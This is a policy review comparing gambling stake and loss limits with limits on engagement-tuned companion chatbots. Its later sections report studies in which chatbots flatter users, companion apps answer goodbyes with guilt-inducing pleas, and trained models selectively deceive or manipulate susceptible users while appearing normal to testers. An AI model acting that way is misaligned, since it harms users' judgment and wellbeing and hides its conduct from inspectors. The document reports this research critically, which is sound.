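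The Gambling Commission collected machine data for April to September 2018 and the same months of 2019, which is the comparison an evaluation would need. But it warns against using the data for a full formal evaluation of how play changed. The data come from two large suppliers and do not represent all machines. In September 2026 the Commission added that it had probably misclassified some bingo premises as arcades. Its *Statistics and research* page lists newer machine data for 2022 to 2023, but these start too late for a pre-pandemic comparison. Because sessions are anonymous, even complete machine data could show only that £1,000 losses on roulette became rarer, not whether the same people lost that much online instead.

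Bank records can show people moving from one product to another, but betting machines take cash. *Understanding gambling spending in Great Britain using payment card data* (Hardy, Hume and colleagues, 2024) notes that cash historically dominated the British gambling market, although debit cards have since become the main form of payment. A bank would see a £200 withdrawal near a betting shop but could not tell whether the customer spent it on roulette or groceries. Withdrawal records can still provide some evidence. The Gambling Commission's *Prohibition of gambling on credit cards* reports that, when the Commission assessed its later ban on gambling with credit cards, a major bank checked whether affected customers had started withdrawing more cash and found no identifiable shift.

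The law also left no good comparison group, because it applied across Great Britain on the same day and Ladbrokes adopted the limit in Northern Ireland too.

*The effects of limiting access to gambling* (Buri, Karjalainen and colleagues, 2025) examined two sets of gambling-machine closures in Finland. It used a difference-in-differences method, which compares the change in gambling among people who lost access to machines with the change among similar people who did not, so that anything affecting both groups equally cancels out. The study found little substitution overall. High-volume gamblers moved some of their spending to other products, but their total gambling still fell. Removing a machine is a stronger measure than lowering its stake, though B2 roulette nearly disappeared after the British cut, which makes the two cases more alike. The Finnish result makes it more likely that British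 players also cut their total losses.

### How far the evidence goes

The cut almost eliminated B2 play and reduced losses on betting-shop machines by about two fifths in its first year. It also made the fastest losses on roulette impossible. Gamblers' total losses probably fell too, by between £290 million and £720 million that year.

The cut probably also reduced harm somewhat, because the savings went mainly to people who bet at high stakes, and problem gamblers were overrepresented among them. The size of that reduction is unknown. The number of problem gamblers may have fallen, but there is no good evidence that it did.

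A study could still reduce this uncertainty if the old records survive. Some players used verified accounts on the terminals before the cut, and bookmakers could match these to the same customers' online accounts. Credit reference agencies could then add data on defaults and arrears without giving researchers any names. The study would compare players who had regularly staked more than £2, whom the cut affected, with players who had never staked more than that.

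If the cut reduced financial harm, arrears should have fallen in the first group relative to the second between April 2019 and February 2020, with the largest falls among those who had staked the most. If players moved their losses online, their deposits there should have risen by about as much as their machine losses fell. Account holders were a small minority and may have differed from anonymous cash players, so the study would not give a national total. But it would follow the same people across products before the pandemic, which none of the existing figures do.

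## What other gambling limits show about capping one feature

After the 2019 cut, players could still choose a faster game, stay longer or gamble on their phones, and bookmakers could still promote whatever earned them most. How well a cap on one feature works despite such changes depends partly on arithmetic and partly on how people respond. Other limits in Britain and abroad provide evidence on how people respond, and at least one of those limits plainly failed.

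### Why £2 slots can cost more than £2 roulette

Forrest and McHale (2017), in *FOB-Ts in British betting shops*, give the minimum gap between plays on B3 slots as 2.5 seconds, which allows 1,440 plays an hour, compared with 180 on B2 roulette. With 6% to 10% of stakes kept by the game, the expected loss at the £2 maximum and full speed is:

**£2 × 1,440 × 0.06 = £173 an hour, rising to £2 × 1,440 × 0.10 = £288 an hour**

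At 8%, it is £230. The figure for £2 roulette is £9.72.

Someone who switched from £100 roulette to £2 slots therefore cut their stake by a factor of 50, but they could play eight times as fast, and the house margin was 2.2 to 3.7 times as large. If they played both games at full speed, their expected hourly loss fell by 41% to 64%. Staying with roulette at £2 would have cut it by 98%.

Most people play for less than the maximum. The Gambling Commission's *Market overview* (2026) reports that the average betting-shop machine session in early 2026 lasted 132 spins and lost the player £12.48, or about 9.5p a spin. Even at that loss per spin, an hour at the fastest pace would cost £136, 14 times the figure for £2 roulette.

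Capping one term of the formula limits the total only if the other terms are also limited. The law caps the stake and speed of B3 games but sets no minimum return to player or maximum playing time, so an operator could still raise the margin and a player could still play for hours.

### The £50 rule of 2015

Forrest and McHale regard the 2015 rule as an experiment in lowering the maximum stake, because most players treated £50 as the limit rather than use an account or go to the counter.

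The study used weekly summaries from the machines' manufacturers, covering February 2014 to October 2016, and adjusted them for the time of year. Many of the figures were already rising or falling before the rule took effect in April 2015, so the study compared later figures both with the level just before the rule and with the level expected from the earlier trend.

The money staked on spins above £50 fell immediately, and in October 2016 it was still less than half its earlier level. But after a period of adjustment, the amount staked on spins at or just under £50 had risen by almost exactly as much. Players were spreading the same total stake over more spins. Sessions became longer on average, and the number of sessions in every band above 45 minutes rose significantly.

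An earlier DCMS evaluation shows this adjustment under way. In the rule's first six months, stakes above £50 were £6.2 billion lower than a year earlier, while stakes of £40 to £50 were £5.1 billion higher. Total stakes on B2 games were 3.7% lower in the first quarter but only 0.7% lower in the second.

Forrest and McHale thought it unlikely that harm had fallen, because a group that probably included many problem gamblers was spending as much money as before and more time. The study found no sign in the data that people were playing more thoughtfully, since the speed of play kept rising as before. Sessions with losses in the hundreds of pounds became more common, but they had been increasing before the rule too, so the study found no strong evidence that the rule had made things worse.

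A lower stake limit can also encourage riskier bets. In an example from the study, a player finds a spin exciting only if it could pay £200. With a £100 limit, he bets £100 on even numbers and has a 19/37, or 51%, chance of losing it all. With a £50 limit, he needs two spins to stake the same money, and an even-number bet would pay only £100, so he splits each £50 across nine single numbers at £5.55 each. The chance that he loses both times is (28/37)², or 57%. The example is artificial, and the weekly data could not show how individuals placed their chips.

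The evidence is mixed on whether players also moved to slots. A Gambling Commission review found that sessions involving only B3 games rose 17% between a year before the rule and a year after it, while those involving only B2 games fell 11%. Forrest and McHale found that slot play was already growing and that the rule barely changed the trend. Their comparison is more convincing because the Commission's didn't account for that growth.

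Players could easily offset the £50 rule because doing so took little extra time. At the fastest pace, staking £3,000 took 10 minutes at £100 a spin and 20 minutes at £50. At £2 a spin it takes 8 hours and 20 minutes, which almost nobody would sit through, so after 2019 the practical way to stake that much in the shop was to change games. On B3 slots, staking £3,000 takes just over an hour.

This is probably why roulette survived the first restriction and nearly disappeared after the second. Two years before the cut, Forrest and McHale cautioned that their result did not mean a lower limit would fail, but they thought it optimistic to limit the stake while neglecting speed and methods of payment.

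Suppliers, like customers, can adapt to a new rule. Forrest and McHale cite a study of a New York rule that made restaurant chains print calorie counts on their menus. The calories in the average Subway meal rose after the chain promoted extra-large sandwiches at an attractive price.

### The 2025 limits on online slots

Britain capped online slots at £5 a spin for all adults on 9 April 2025 and at £2 for those aged 18 to 24 on 21 May. According to the *Online Slots Stake Limit Impact Assessment*, the government preferred a flat limit partly because operators could implement it easily and customers could understand it. The *Government response to consultation* reports that many respondents wanted the online limit to match the limits on land-based machines. For adults over 24, the online maximum is still two and a half times the betting-shop maximum.

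The table uses the Gambling Commission's *Gambling business data on gambling to March 2026 (published May 2026)* (2026), which covers about 70% of the online market. The last three rows are calculated from its monthly figures.

| Online slots | January to March 2025 | January to March 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total yield | £689m | £773m | +12.2% |
| Sessions | 171.6m | 202.5m | +18.0% |
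| Yield per session | £4.01 | £3.82 | −4.9% |
| Active accounts, added up over the three months | 13.6m | 14.4m | +5.9% |
| Spins per active account per month | 1,717 | 1,739 | +1.2% |
| Yield per spin | 2.94p | 3.08p | +4.7% |

On this breakdown, the number of sessions rose by 18% and players' average loss per session fell by 4.9%. Their total losses, or yield, therefore rose by 12% (1.180 × 0.951 = 1.122). A regulator who looked only at losses per session would have concluded that the limits were working.

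However, the fall in yield per session may not be real, because some operators changed how they measured sessions during the year. If the new method counts one long visit as two short ones, the number of sessions rises and the yield per session falls, even if nobody plays differently. About 10 million such extra sessions, out of 202 million, would be enough to account for the whole fall. The same problem affects the 12% drop in sessions longer than an hour.

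Accounts and spins, which don't depend on how operators define a session, give a second breakdown of the 12.2% rise in losses. Active accounts rose by 5.9%, spins per account by 1.2% and the average loss per spin by 4.7% (1.059 × 1.012 × 1.047 = 1.122). Some of the rise in loss per spin will be inflation. A £5 spin on a game that keeps 5% of stakes costs 25p on average, about eight times the typical loss per spin, so the limit probably never affected the great majority of spins.

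None of this shows what would have happened without the limits. Other online casino games, which the slots limits do not cover, offer a rough comparison. Their yield rose by 11.3% over the same period, almost as much as that of slots, so the limits had no obvious effect on how much players lost on slots overall. However, anyone who switched from slots to a game such as online roulette would have raised the yield of the other games. Yield per active account on those games rose by 12%, as one would expect if some high-staking players had switched, though this proves little by itself.

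The longer trend doesn't suggest a slowdown either. Figures in *Proposed changes to Gambling Commission fees* imply that online casino yield grew by about 9% a year between 2019/20 and 2024/25. *UK Gambling Yield Hit a Record £17.5bn* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that it grew by 14.8% in the year the limits began.

The limits may still have protected the small group who used to stake £20 or £50 a spin, an effect that averages over millions of accounts would hide. The National Centre for Social Research (NatCen) is evaluating the limits and several other reforms, using surveys, interviews and operator data. Sutcliffe (2026), in *Evaluation update*, wrote for the Commission that a report would appear by the end of 2026, and a ministerial answer from May, published by UK Parliament, also gave 2026. The report does not appear to have come out by early December.

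The age rule would allow a better test than any available for the 2019 cut. A 24-year-old can stake up to £2 and a 25-year-old up to £5, but the two are otherwise much alike. If the operators' data include ages, researchers could compare the losses of players just under and just over 25, and what each group spends on other games.

Earlier rules on the design of online slots set a minimum of 2.5 seconds per spin, ended automatic play, and banned sounds and lights that make a loss feel like a win, according to The Independent's *Gambling companies ordered to slow down addictive online slot machines*. The Gambling Commission's *Assessment of online games design changes* concluded that the rules appeared to have made play less intense while slots kept growing in popularity. As with the stake limits, people used the less intense product more, although slots might well have grown anyway.

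### Compulsory loss limits in Finland

A loss limit caps how much players can lose but lets them choose how to play. Faster spins, bigger stakes and worse odds all use up the limit sooner. Finland has tried compulsory loss limits, which require players to identify themselves and accept a maximum loss before they start. Researchers call this mandatory precommitment.

*Availability restrictions and mandatory precommitment in land-based gambling* (Marionneau, Selin and colleagues, 2024) examines weekly sales from January 2019 to July 2022 at Veikkaus, the Finnish gambling monopoly. Because Veikkaus sold gambling both on land and online, its data could show people moving between the two.

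Total gambling fell over the period, mainly because people spent less on machines. In the study, the pandemic closures of machines were associated with a fall of 15 points on an index that starts at 100 in January 2019. Four other measures were each associated with a fall of 9 to 11 points: lower daily loss limits online, lower monthly loss limits online, compulsory identification on machines outside casinos, and compulsory loss limits on land-based machines.

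These estimates are less precise than they look. Several measures overlapped with each other and with the pandemic, and the lower daily and monthly online limits began on the same day. The published model has no separate term for a general decline in gambling. If machines were losing popularity anyway, which is likely according to the study, part of that decline would show up in the model as an effect of whichever permanent measures came late in the period.

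Online sales in Finland in 2020 are more persuasive evidence. When the country closed its gambling machines in March, sales of the online versions rose by about 20 points. In May the government cut the monthly loss limit on fast online games from €2,000 to €500, and sales fell below their starting level before the machines had reopened. In October the limit returned to €2,000, and sales of fast online games rose again. Other things changed in those months, but sales moved in the expected direction both times. This suggests that capping the substitute can stop much of the displacement.

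Leaving a close substitute uncapped had the opposite effect. In June 2021, Veikkaus introduced identification and a daily purchase limit of €1,500 for a popular sports-betting product in shops, but not for betting on horses. Sports betting then fell and horse betting rose. (Sports betting usually dips in summer, so the limit was probably only part of the reason.)

Some gamblers may have moved to foreign websites, whose sales Veikkaus has no data on. These sites' estimated share of Finnish online gambling rose from 35% to 41% between 2019 and 2021, and their casino revenue rose by about €65 million. Even if that whole increase came from former machine players, it would replace less than a tenth of the nearly €700 million that Veikkaus earned from machines outside casinos in 2019.

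### Removing machines in Norway and Italy

Norway removed gambling machines from public places in 2007 and later introduced fewer, less harmful ones. *Addressing gambling harms by reducing the supply of electronic gambling machines* (Marionneau, Mandolesi and colleagues, 2022) summarises research that found lower consumption and less need for treatment afterwards. Online gambling did not increase at first but did in the longer term. The Italian region of Piedmont removed half its machines, reduced the number of venues offering them and restricted opening hours. Gambling, at-risk gambling and requests for help all fell there.

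Milder cuts achieved less. Italy agreed nationally to reduce its machines by 35%, and Finland began to remove 43% of those outside casinos. The study concluded that neither policy appeared to have reduced total consumption. The Finnish result is weak evidence because the study had only two months of data between the first removals and the pandemic.

In Finland, Veikkaus planned mainly to remove some machines from places that had many, and the policy did not aim to reduce the number of places with machines. A retailers' representative expected little effect if a shop with five machines replaced its two least profitable with one that earned more. In Italy, newspaper reports accused the industry of bringing old machines out of storage before the government fixed the baseline for an earlier plan to remove 30% of machines. The official count rose from 378,109 to 418,210 in about five months. A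 30% cut from the higher number would leave about 28,000 more machines in place than the same cut from the lower one.

These results fit the Finnish study of machine closures by Buri and colleagues, which tracked people's spending and found little substitution. People seem to gamble less when a product disappears or becomes hard to reach, but to use what is left when it becomes only a little scarcer.

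### An experiment with gambling messages

Most evidence on gambling limits comes from before-and-after comparisons, but Rockloff, Browne and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people to groups in *Direct gambling marketing, direct harm*. They recruited Australians who bet on sports or races at least once a fortnight and were willing to stop receiving marketing. One group had to opt out of emails, texts, app notifications and calls from every bookmaker they used, and send proof. The control group kept receiving messages. Over two weeks in August 2023, both groups answered a survey every 48 hours about their bets and any harm, such as feeling distressed about their betting.

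The 96 people who opted out placed 23% fewer bets than the 131 in the control group (9.6 against 12.5 over the fortnight). They also spent 39% less (A$113 against A$186) and reported 67% fewer harms. All three differences were statistically significant. The gap in the number of bets narrowed over the two weeks, but the gaps in spending and harms did not clearly narrow.

These are large effects for unsubscribing from some messages, and the experiment has a serious flaw. The researchers excluded 151 people, about three in five of those assigned to opt out, because they never sent proof that they had done so. People who contact every bookmaker and return the screenshots may be more careful with money, or keener to cut down, than those who don't, and the control group contains both kinds of people.

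If opting out had no effect and the control group had the same mix of diligent and less diligent people, a rough calculation suggests that the less diligent would have to spend about A$231 each, twice as much as the diligent, to produce the gap in spending. They would have to report more than four times as many harms to produce the gap in harm. Differences that large seem unlikely among people who all volunteered for the same study, so the messages probably have some effect, though perhaps a good deal less than 39%.

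The study has other weaknesses. Participants reported their own betting and knew whether they had opted out, and some may have taken the request as a cue to have a break. The researchers did not register their analysis in advance, and did not ask about other forms of gambling, so they could not tell whether participants had switched to those instead. Still, it is the only randomised study here that tried to measure harm directly. Rockloff and colleagues suggest capping the number of messages or sending them only to customers who ask.

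### Time and loss limits on new British machines

On 30 September 2026, the Gambling Commission decided that players on new machines must set limits on time and losses or accept default limits. Evans (2026) reports in *Personal limits and real-time staff alerts to be mandatory* that the defaults can be at most 20 minutes and a net loss of £150. Players can choose limits of up to 60 minutes and £450.

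A £150 loss limit corrects a weakness of the stake limit, because players cannot lose more than £150 even if the game is faster or its return is worse. A player on slots at £2 a spin would lose £58 to £96 on average in 20 minutes at full speed. The time limit would therefore usually end the session first, and the loss limit would mainly stop players on unlucky runs.

Without an enforced pause, players who reach a limit could start again or move to the next machine, since most are anonymous and pay cash. The Gambling Commission's original proposal of January 2025 included a mandatory break, according to the law firm Harris Hagan. The limits will also take effect slowly because existing machines are exempt, whereas the 2019 cut covered every terminal on the same day, as Tupikova (2026) reports in *Gambling Commission Sets Limits for New Gaming Machines From June 2027*. The new rules also ban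 "turbo" and "slam-stop" features, which let players speed up a spin.

Bookmakers had already tried milder measures. From March 2014, terminals displayed an alert after 30 minutes of play or £250 of spending, and players could later set their own limits. An early evaluation cited by Forrest and McHale found no strong effect on behaviour.

### Which limits have the best evidence

The table ranks the measures by how good the evidence is that they reduce gambling overall, starting with the strongest.

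| Kind of limit | Evidence | Closest chatbot limit |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a product, or nearly so | Fairly strong: Norway, Piedmont, the Finnish closures and the collapse of B2 roulette after 2019 | New York's bans for minors, which remove most of what makes a chatbot a companion |
| Compulsory loss limits tied to the player's identity | Moderate: Finnish sales followed the limits down and up, but other measures overlapped | A daily time limit tied to an account |
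| Fewer marketing messages | Moderate to weak: large effects in a randomised trial with heavy exclusions | A ban or cap on notifications |
| Slower games and plainer design | Weak: play seems to have become less intense while total use grew | Bans on points, rewards and pleas to stay |
| A moderate cap on each play | Poor: no visible fall in total losses after the £5 online limit, and players offset the £50 rule | Partial limits on memory or affection, or a session limit with no required break |
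| Alerts | Poor: no strong effect in an early evaluation | Break reminders |

The order of the second and third rows is debatable. The marketing trial measured harm, which the Finnish sales data cannot show, but it followed 227 people for two weeks. The Finnish data cover all licensed gambling in the country for three and a half years.

A session limit with no required break resembles the £50 rule because users can start a new conversation about as easily as gamblers can stake £50 twice.

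One company ran nearly all of Finland's licensed gambling, so a player who reached the loss limit had few legal alternatives. California's two-hour limit on chatbots lacks that advantage. For a Californian teenager, a rival company's chatbot may be a closer substitute than horse betting was for Finnish sports bettors. The Finnish evidence therefore supports a limit shared across companies much more strongly than one that each company applies separately.

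## Whether engagement-tuned chatbots harm their users, and through which features

A cap on a chatbot feature reduces harm only if that feature makes people worse off. Experiments show fairly clearly that tuning changes how people use chatbots, but they provide much less evidence about whether the change hurts anyone.

### Training a chatbot to keep people talking

Chai Research runs an app where people chat with characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company tuned its chatbot and tested the result on its customers.

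Chai trained a small model on 50 million partial conversations to predict whether a user would send another message after a given chatbot reply. For each user message, the chatbot drafted four replies and sent the one the small model rated most likely to keep the user talking. This was a fairly mild form of tuning because the underlying chatbot stayed the same, but the best version still increased the number of messages per conversation by up to 70%.

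Chai also ran a 30-day test on new users, with a separate group for each of three signals and a fourth group that got no tuning.

| What the small model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in share of users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will send another message | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user will not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

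The version that lengthened conversations the most did the least to bring people back, so a limit on session length would miss many of tuning's effects. Some of the increase in return visits may also have been harmless, since the replies users don't want to replace may simply be better ones.

Slower replies shortened conversations slightly. Conversations became 3% shorter when Chai delayed each reply by one second and 6% shorter when it delayed each by two seconds.

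The paper is unfinished in places, with an "X" where some results should be, and the chatbot was very small by today's standards. Chai also measured nothing about its users' lives. But it randomly assigned thousands of people, so it is hard to doubt that even crude tuning raises engagement.

Chatbots in general became warmer between 2023 and 2025. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) used an AI model to score 100 others released in that period for relationship-seeking behaviour, such as humour, claims of feeling and signs of interest in the user. Scores rose by almost a point a year on a ten-point scale. The trend does not show that developers were pursuing longer conversations, since training on users' ratings could produce the same result.

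### What users reward

Developers typically train chatbots on which replies people prefer in short exchanges. In 2024, Marcus Williams and colleagues trained language models to win positive feedback from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate or deceive users who rewarded that behavior. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were open to manipulation, the models learned to target them and behaved normally with the rest. If real products did the same, an inspector with an ordinary test account would probably see nothing wrong.

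In an experiment reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 Americans tried three unlabelled versions of a chatbot. One agreed with them, one stayed neutral and one challenged their views. When asked which they would like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic version, compared with about a third expected by chance. They tended to choose it because they felt it understood them best and was easy to talk to, and they were no more likely than participants who chose another version to base their choice on how useful the advice was.

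First impressions also exaggerate the appeal of warmth. In an experiment by Kirk and colleagues, people rated relationship-seeking versions of a chatbot 11 points more engaging (out of 100) than colder versions after one conversation, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. A developer who collects ratings after a single chat will therefore build a warmer product than people would choose after a month.

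### Flattery and quarrels

The best evidence of a harmful feature concerns sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how common it is. The 11 leading models they tested endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also gave the models posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. When the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

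The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in all. In the most realistic one, 800 people each discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. On a seven-point scale, those who got a sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right than those who got a non-sycophantic one. They were also half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends, a drop of about 10%.

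The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where people read a reply to an imaginary dispute. Those who read the flattering reply were 28% less willing to make amends in one experiment and 21% less willing in the other. However, the comparison reply took the forum's view that the reader was in the wrong, so part of the gap may come from criticism making people more apologetic rather than flattery making them less so.

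Neither a warm, human-like style nor telling people that the reply came from an AI system significantly changed how far the flattery swayed them. All twelve of the new state laws on AI companions require that disclosure, but it seems to offer little protection against flattery.

Cheng and colleagues measured participants' intentions straight after one exchange and did not check whether anyone later apologised. Ibrahim and colleagues came closer to ordinary use with a three-week trial. They assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

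The sycophantic group became less satisfied with their dealings with other people than the neutral group did (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). This gap of 0.20 standard deviations means that a random member of the neutral group would be more satisfied than a random member of the sycophantic group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The sycophantic group also became almost as inclined to seek advice from the chatbot as from friends and family.

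The sycophantic group spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did, felt about as well understood by them, and showed no less intellectual humility. Emotional wellbeing did not differ either. The researchers had listed satisfaction as an exploratory measure, so the main negative finding needs to be replicated. They chose topics where uncritical support could do damage, which probably makes the effect larger than it would be in everyday use. But the chatbot forgot each conversation and the study lasted only three weeks, which may have made the effect smaller.

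The main effects were no stronger among people with weaker social ties. If this finding holds up, a rule against flattery would have some benefit for people who are neither lonely nor young.

### Affection and dose

Kirk and colleagues ran the most informative trial of simulated affection. They used a steering vector, a direction in a model's internal calculations that researchers can add or subtract to strengthen or weaken one trait. Its settings ran from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (intensely friendly), with the ordinary model at 0. They assigned 2,028 British adults to different settings and had them talk to their chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, about either personal matters or political issues.

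| Outcome | Relationship-seeking compared with relationship-avoiding settings |
|---|---|
| How engaging people found it | +7.4 points out of 100 |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 points |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 points |
| Reliance on it | +2.7 points |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health (depression, anxiety, wellbeing) | 0.00 standard deviations (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05) |
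| Social health (loneliness, social contact) | +0.04 standard deviations (−0.02 to 0.10) |

The affectionate settings made people more attached but had no detectable effect on their health. These null results are unusually precise. At this dose and over this period, the interval for emotional health excludes an average effect much larger than 0.05 standard deviations in either direction.

Users' sadness at the end of conversations, which the researchers call separation distress, grew over the month on every setting, and faster on the affectionate ones. Most of the rise came in the last week, when users were about to lose daily access. Meanwhile, users found the affectionate settings less engaging as the weeks passed.

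The researchers found that 23% of participants showed a pattern of wanting something more while liking it less, which they compared with the early stages of dependence. About one additional person showed the pattern for every 23 who used an affectionate setting instead of a cold one, or for every 11 when the conversations were also personal. The pattern describes only the direction in which wanting and liking changed over four weeks. It is not a diagnosis, and someone could fit it and be fine.

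Users' attachment and their wish for future companionship peaked when the chatbot's affection was set to about +0.5. Both were lower at +1, where the chatbot seems to have put people off. A rule that reduced affection from extreme to moderate could therefore make a chatbot more compelling. A partial limit on claims of feeling might have the same effect, but a complete ban would avoid it. The typical model released in 2025 scored about 0.28, below the peak, so reducing its affection should reduce attachment.

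People who talked to the chatbot about personal matters came to rely on it more than those who talked about politics, by 8.6 points. They also ended the month with slightly worse emotional health, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they were no worse off than people in a parallel study who had talked to the chatbot only once, so the month of personal conversations may have failed to help them rather than harmed them.

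### Memory and goodbyes

The same trial tested memory, which both California and New York restrict for minors. Only some participants had a chatbot that could use their earlier conversations. Participants noticed the difference, rating the chatbot's memory at 84 out of 100 with the feature and 33 without it. But memory had no detectable effect on how much they liked the chatbot, how engaging they found it, or their emotional and social health. It made them see the chatbot as slightly more of a friend and less of a tool, by 3 points.

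This evidence only weakly supports the memory limits. Memory might matter more after a year of long conversations than after a month of short ones, and adults may respond differently from teenagers. But a limit causes problems from the first day, such as a chatbot forgetting a user's peanut allergy.

Companion apps often respond to goodbyes with pleas like those Rauh and colleagues received when they threatened to leave. In 2025, Julian De Freitas and colleagues examined 1,200 goodbyes on popular companion apps and found that about four in ten drew emotionally manipulative replies, such as ones that expressed neediness, tried to make the user feel guilty or hinted at something the user would miss. In experiments with about 3,300 American adults, such replies raised engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment.

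The fourteenfold difference is relative to a small baseline, because people who get a plain goodbye have little reason to say anything more. The extra conversation may last only a few messages. Still, this is good evidence that a specific feature prolongs use without making it more enjoyable, and such evidence is unusual. It does not show lasting harm, but users would lose almost nothing if such replies were banned.

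### Minutes a day

The case for a cap on time depends on longer use doing more harm. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the most quoted evidence, a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The 981 participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

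Participants were not randomly assigned an amount of time to spend with the chatbot. Those who chose to spend longer ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after allowing for where they had started. This is a correlation, so the extra time may not have caused the difference. For example, someone whose relationship breaks up in the second week may become lonely and talk to a chatbot more, and adjusting for their answers on the first day cannot account for that.

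The random comparisons suggest less harm. Design affected how long people used the chatbot each day, which was 6.2 minutes with the expressive voice, 5.6 with the neutral voice and 4.4 with text. At equal daily use, people with either voice were slightly less lonely than those with text, by 0.03 to 0.04 points on a four-point scale, and less dependent on the chatbot, by 0.07 to 0.11 points on a five-point scale. The most human-sounding version didn't appear to do more harm, even though people used it most.

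I would not put much weight on those differences either. Voice led people to talk for longer, so holding minutes equal compares an ordinary voice user with an unusually keen text user, and the two may differ in other ways. The advantage of voice also shrank among people who used it more.

Every participant used a chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether using one is better than not using one. Loneliness and socialising fell a little over the month across all groups, but the season could explain both changes.

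Participants also spent little time with the chatbots, averaging 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged under 28. California's daily limit for minors is 120 minutes. None of these trials tested people who used chatbots enough for that limit to affect them, and all of them studied adults, whereas most of the American limits protect minors.

### Why heavy users look worse off

Surveys reach long-term users of companion apps, but they have the same selection problem as surveys of betting-machine players, because both products may attract people who were already struggling.

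Suppose that 200 people in 1,000 are lonely, and that 30% of the lonely people and 10% of the rest use a companion chatbot heavily. Of the 140 heavy users, 60 are lonely, or 43%. Among the other 860 people, 16% are lonely. Heavy users are therefore about 2.6 times as likely to be lonely, even though the chatbot has made nobody lonely in this example.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who used it intensely at the start tended to do so at the end. Those who used it intensely at the end had lower wellbeing, after adjusting for their wellbeing a year before. They also spent less time with other people in person, which accounted for most of the link between intense use and lower wellbeing.

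This fits the fear that companions crowd out human company, but also other explanations. The researchers measured later use, social contact and wellbeing in the same survey, so a person might have turned to the chatbot after losing touch with friends. More than 60% of the original participants did not return. The link through social contact was also very small, with use one standard deviation more intense corresponding to wellbeing about 0.02 standard deviations lower.

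The randomised trials have not confirmed the crowding-out theory. Ibrahim and colleagues saw no change in time spent with others, and Kirk and colleagues found no effect on social health. But a few minutes of chat a day could hardly crowd out much, so these results don't rule out an effect at four hours a day.

### What users report

Posts on Reddit describe experiences that short trials miss. In *Frictionless Love*, Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract 8,207 descriptions of interactions from 248,830 posts in seven communities about AI companions. They then used it to list the benefits, harms and any signs of addiction in each description.

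The collection is weaker evidence than its size suggests. One user wrote that after sending an AI boyfriend a picture of a burrito, they were "blushing and squirming and completely distracted at work". The model labelled this as a benefit (a better mood), a harm (distraction) and two signs of addiction. The same category can therefore include both a brief distraction and a serious compulsion. The researchers also took only upvoted posts from the largest community, r/CharacterAI, and this may favour dramatic ones.

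The study is more useful for comparing kinds of companion. Reports of disrupted daily life were more common with companions that acted as a coach (25% of interactions) than with those that acted as a friend (17%). Chatbots that give advice and set goals can evidently disrupt daily life too, not only the romantic ones that worry most legislators. The researchers describe the results as associations, not diagnoses.

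Shen and colleagues sorted their cases of self-described addiction into three types. The largest group, with 125 cases, was absorbed in role-play with fictional characters. Another 86 had a strong attachment to a companion, and 13 could not stop asking questions. Among the role-players, 22 blamed the freedom to customise characters and scenes, and 13 of those attached to a companion blamed its constant agreement.

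Customisation is not among the twelve features that New York bars for minors, so a law aimed at false friendship could miss part of the largest group. However, twenty-two of the role-players already struggled with excessive daydreaming, which the chatbot made more vivid. The users' accounts are most useful for suggesting which features to test.

In their app audit, Rauh and colleagues counted 276 "dark patterns", designs that benefit the company at the user's expense, including notifications that are on by default. They did not measure how these designs affected users either.

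### Evidence of benefit

Some chatbots help people. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) describes a trial for adults in the United States and Britain whose romantic relationship had ended. One group had a single session with a chatbot that tried to change how they thought about the breakup, and the other only filled in questionnaires. The session reduced distress, and the benefit lasted beyond that day. Because the control group talked to nobody, a diary or a patient friend might have helped as much. The chatbot was also built for one useful conversation, which is close to the opposite of engagement tuning.

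Evidence on companions is less encouraging, though not alarming. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted with a companion every day or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. With about 90 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed an effect smaller than 0.4 standard deviations, but it is a reason not to assume that companions are addictive by nature.

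People also feel better in the moment. In the British trial, the affectionate settings lifted mood after a conversation by 2.5 points out of 100 more than the cold ones did, although the gain faded over the month. The Reddit posts contain about as many benefits as harms, though this may be partly because the researchers asked the model to look for both. Among the benefits, one user with an eating disorder described a companion that encouraged them to eat and keep taking their medication.

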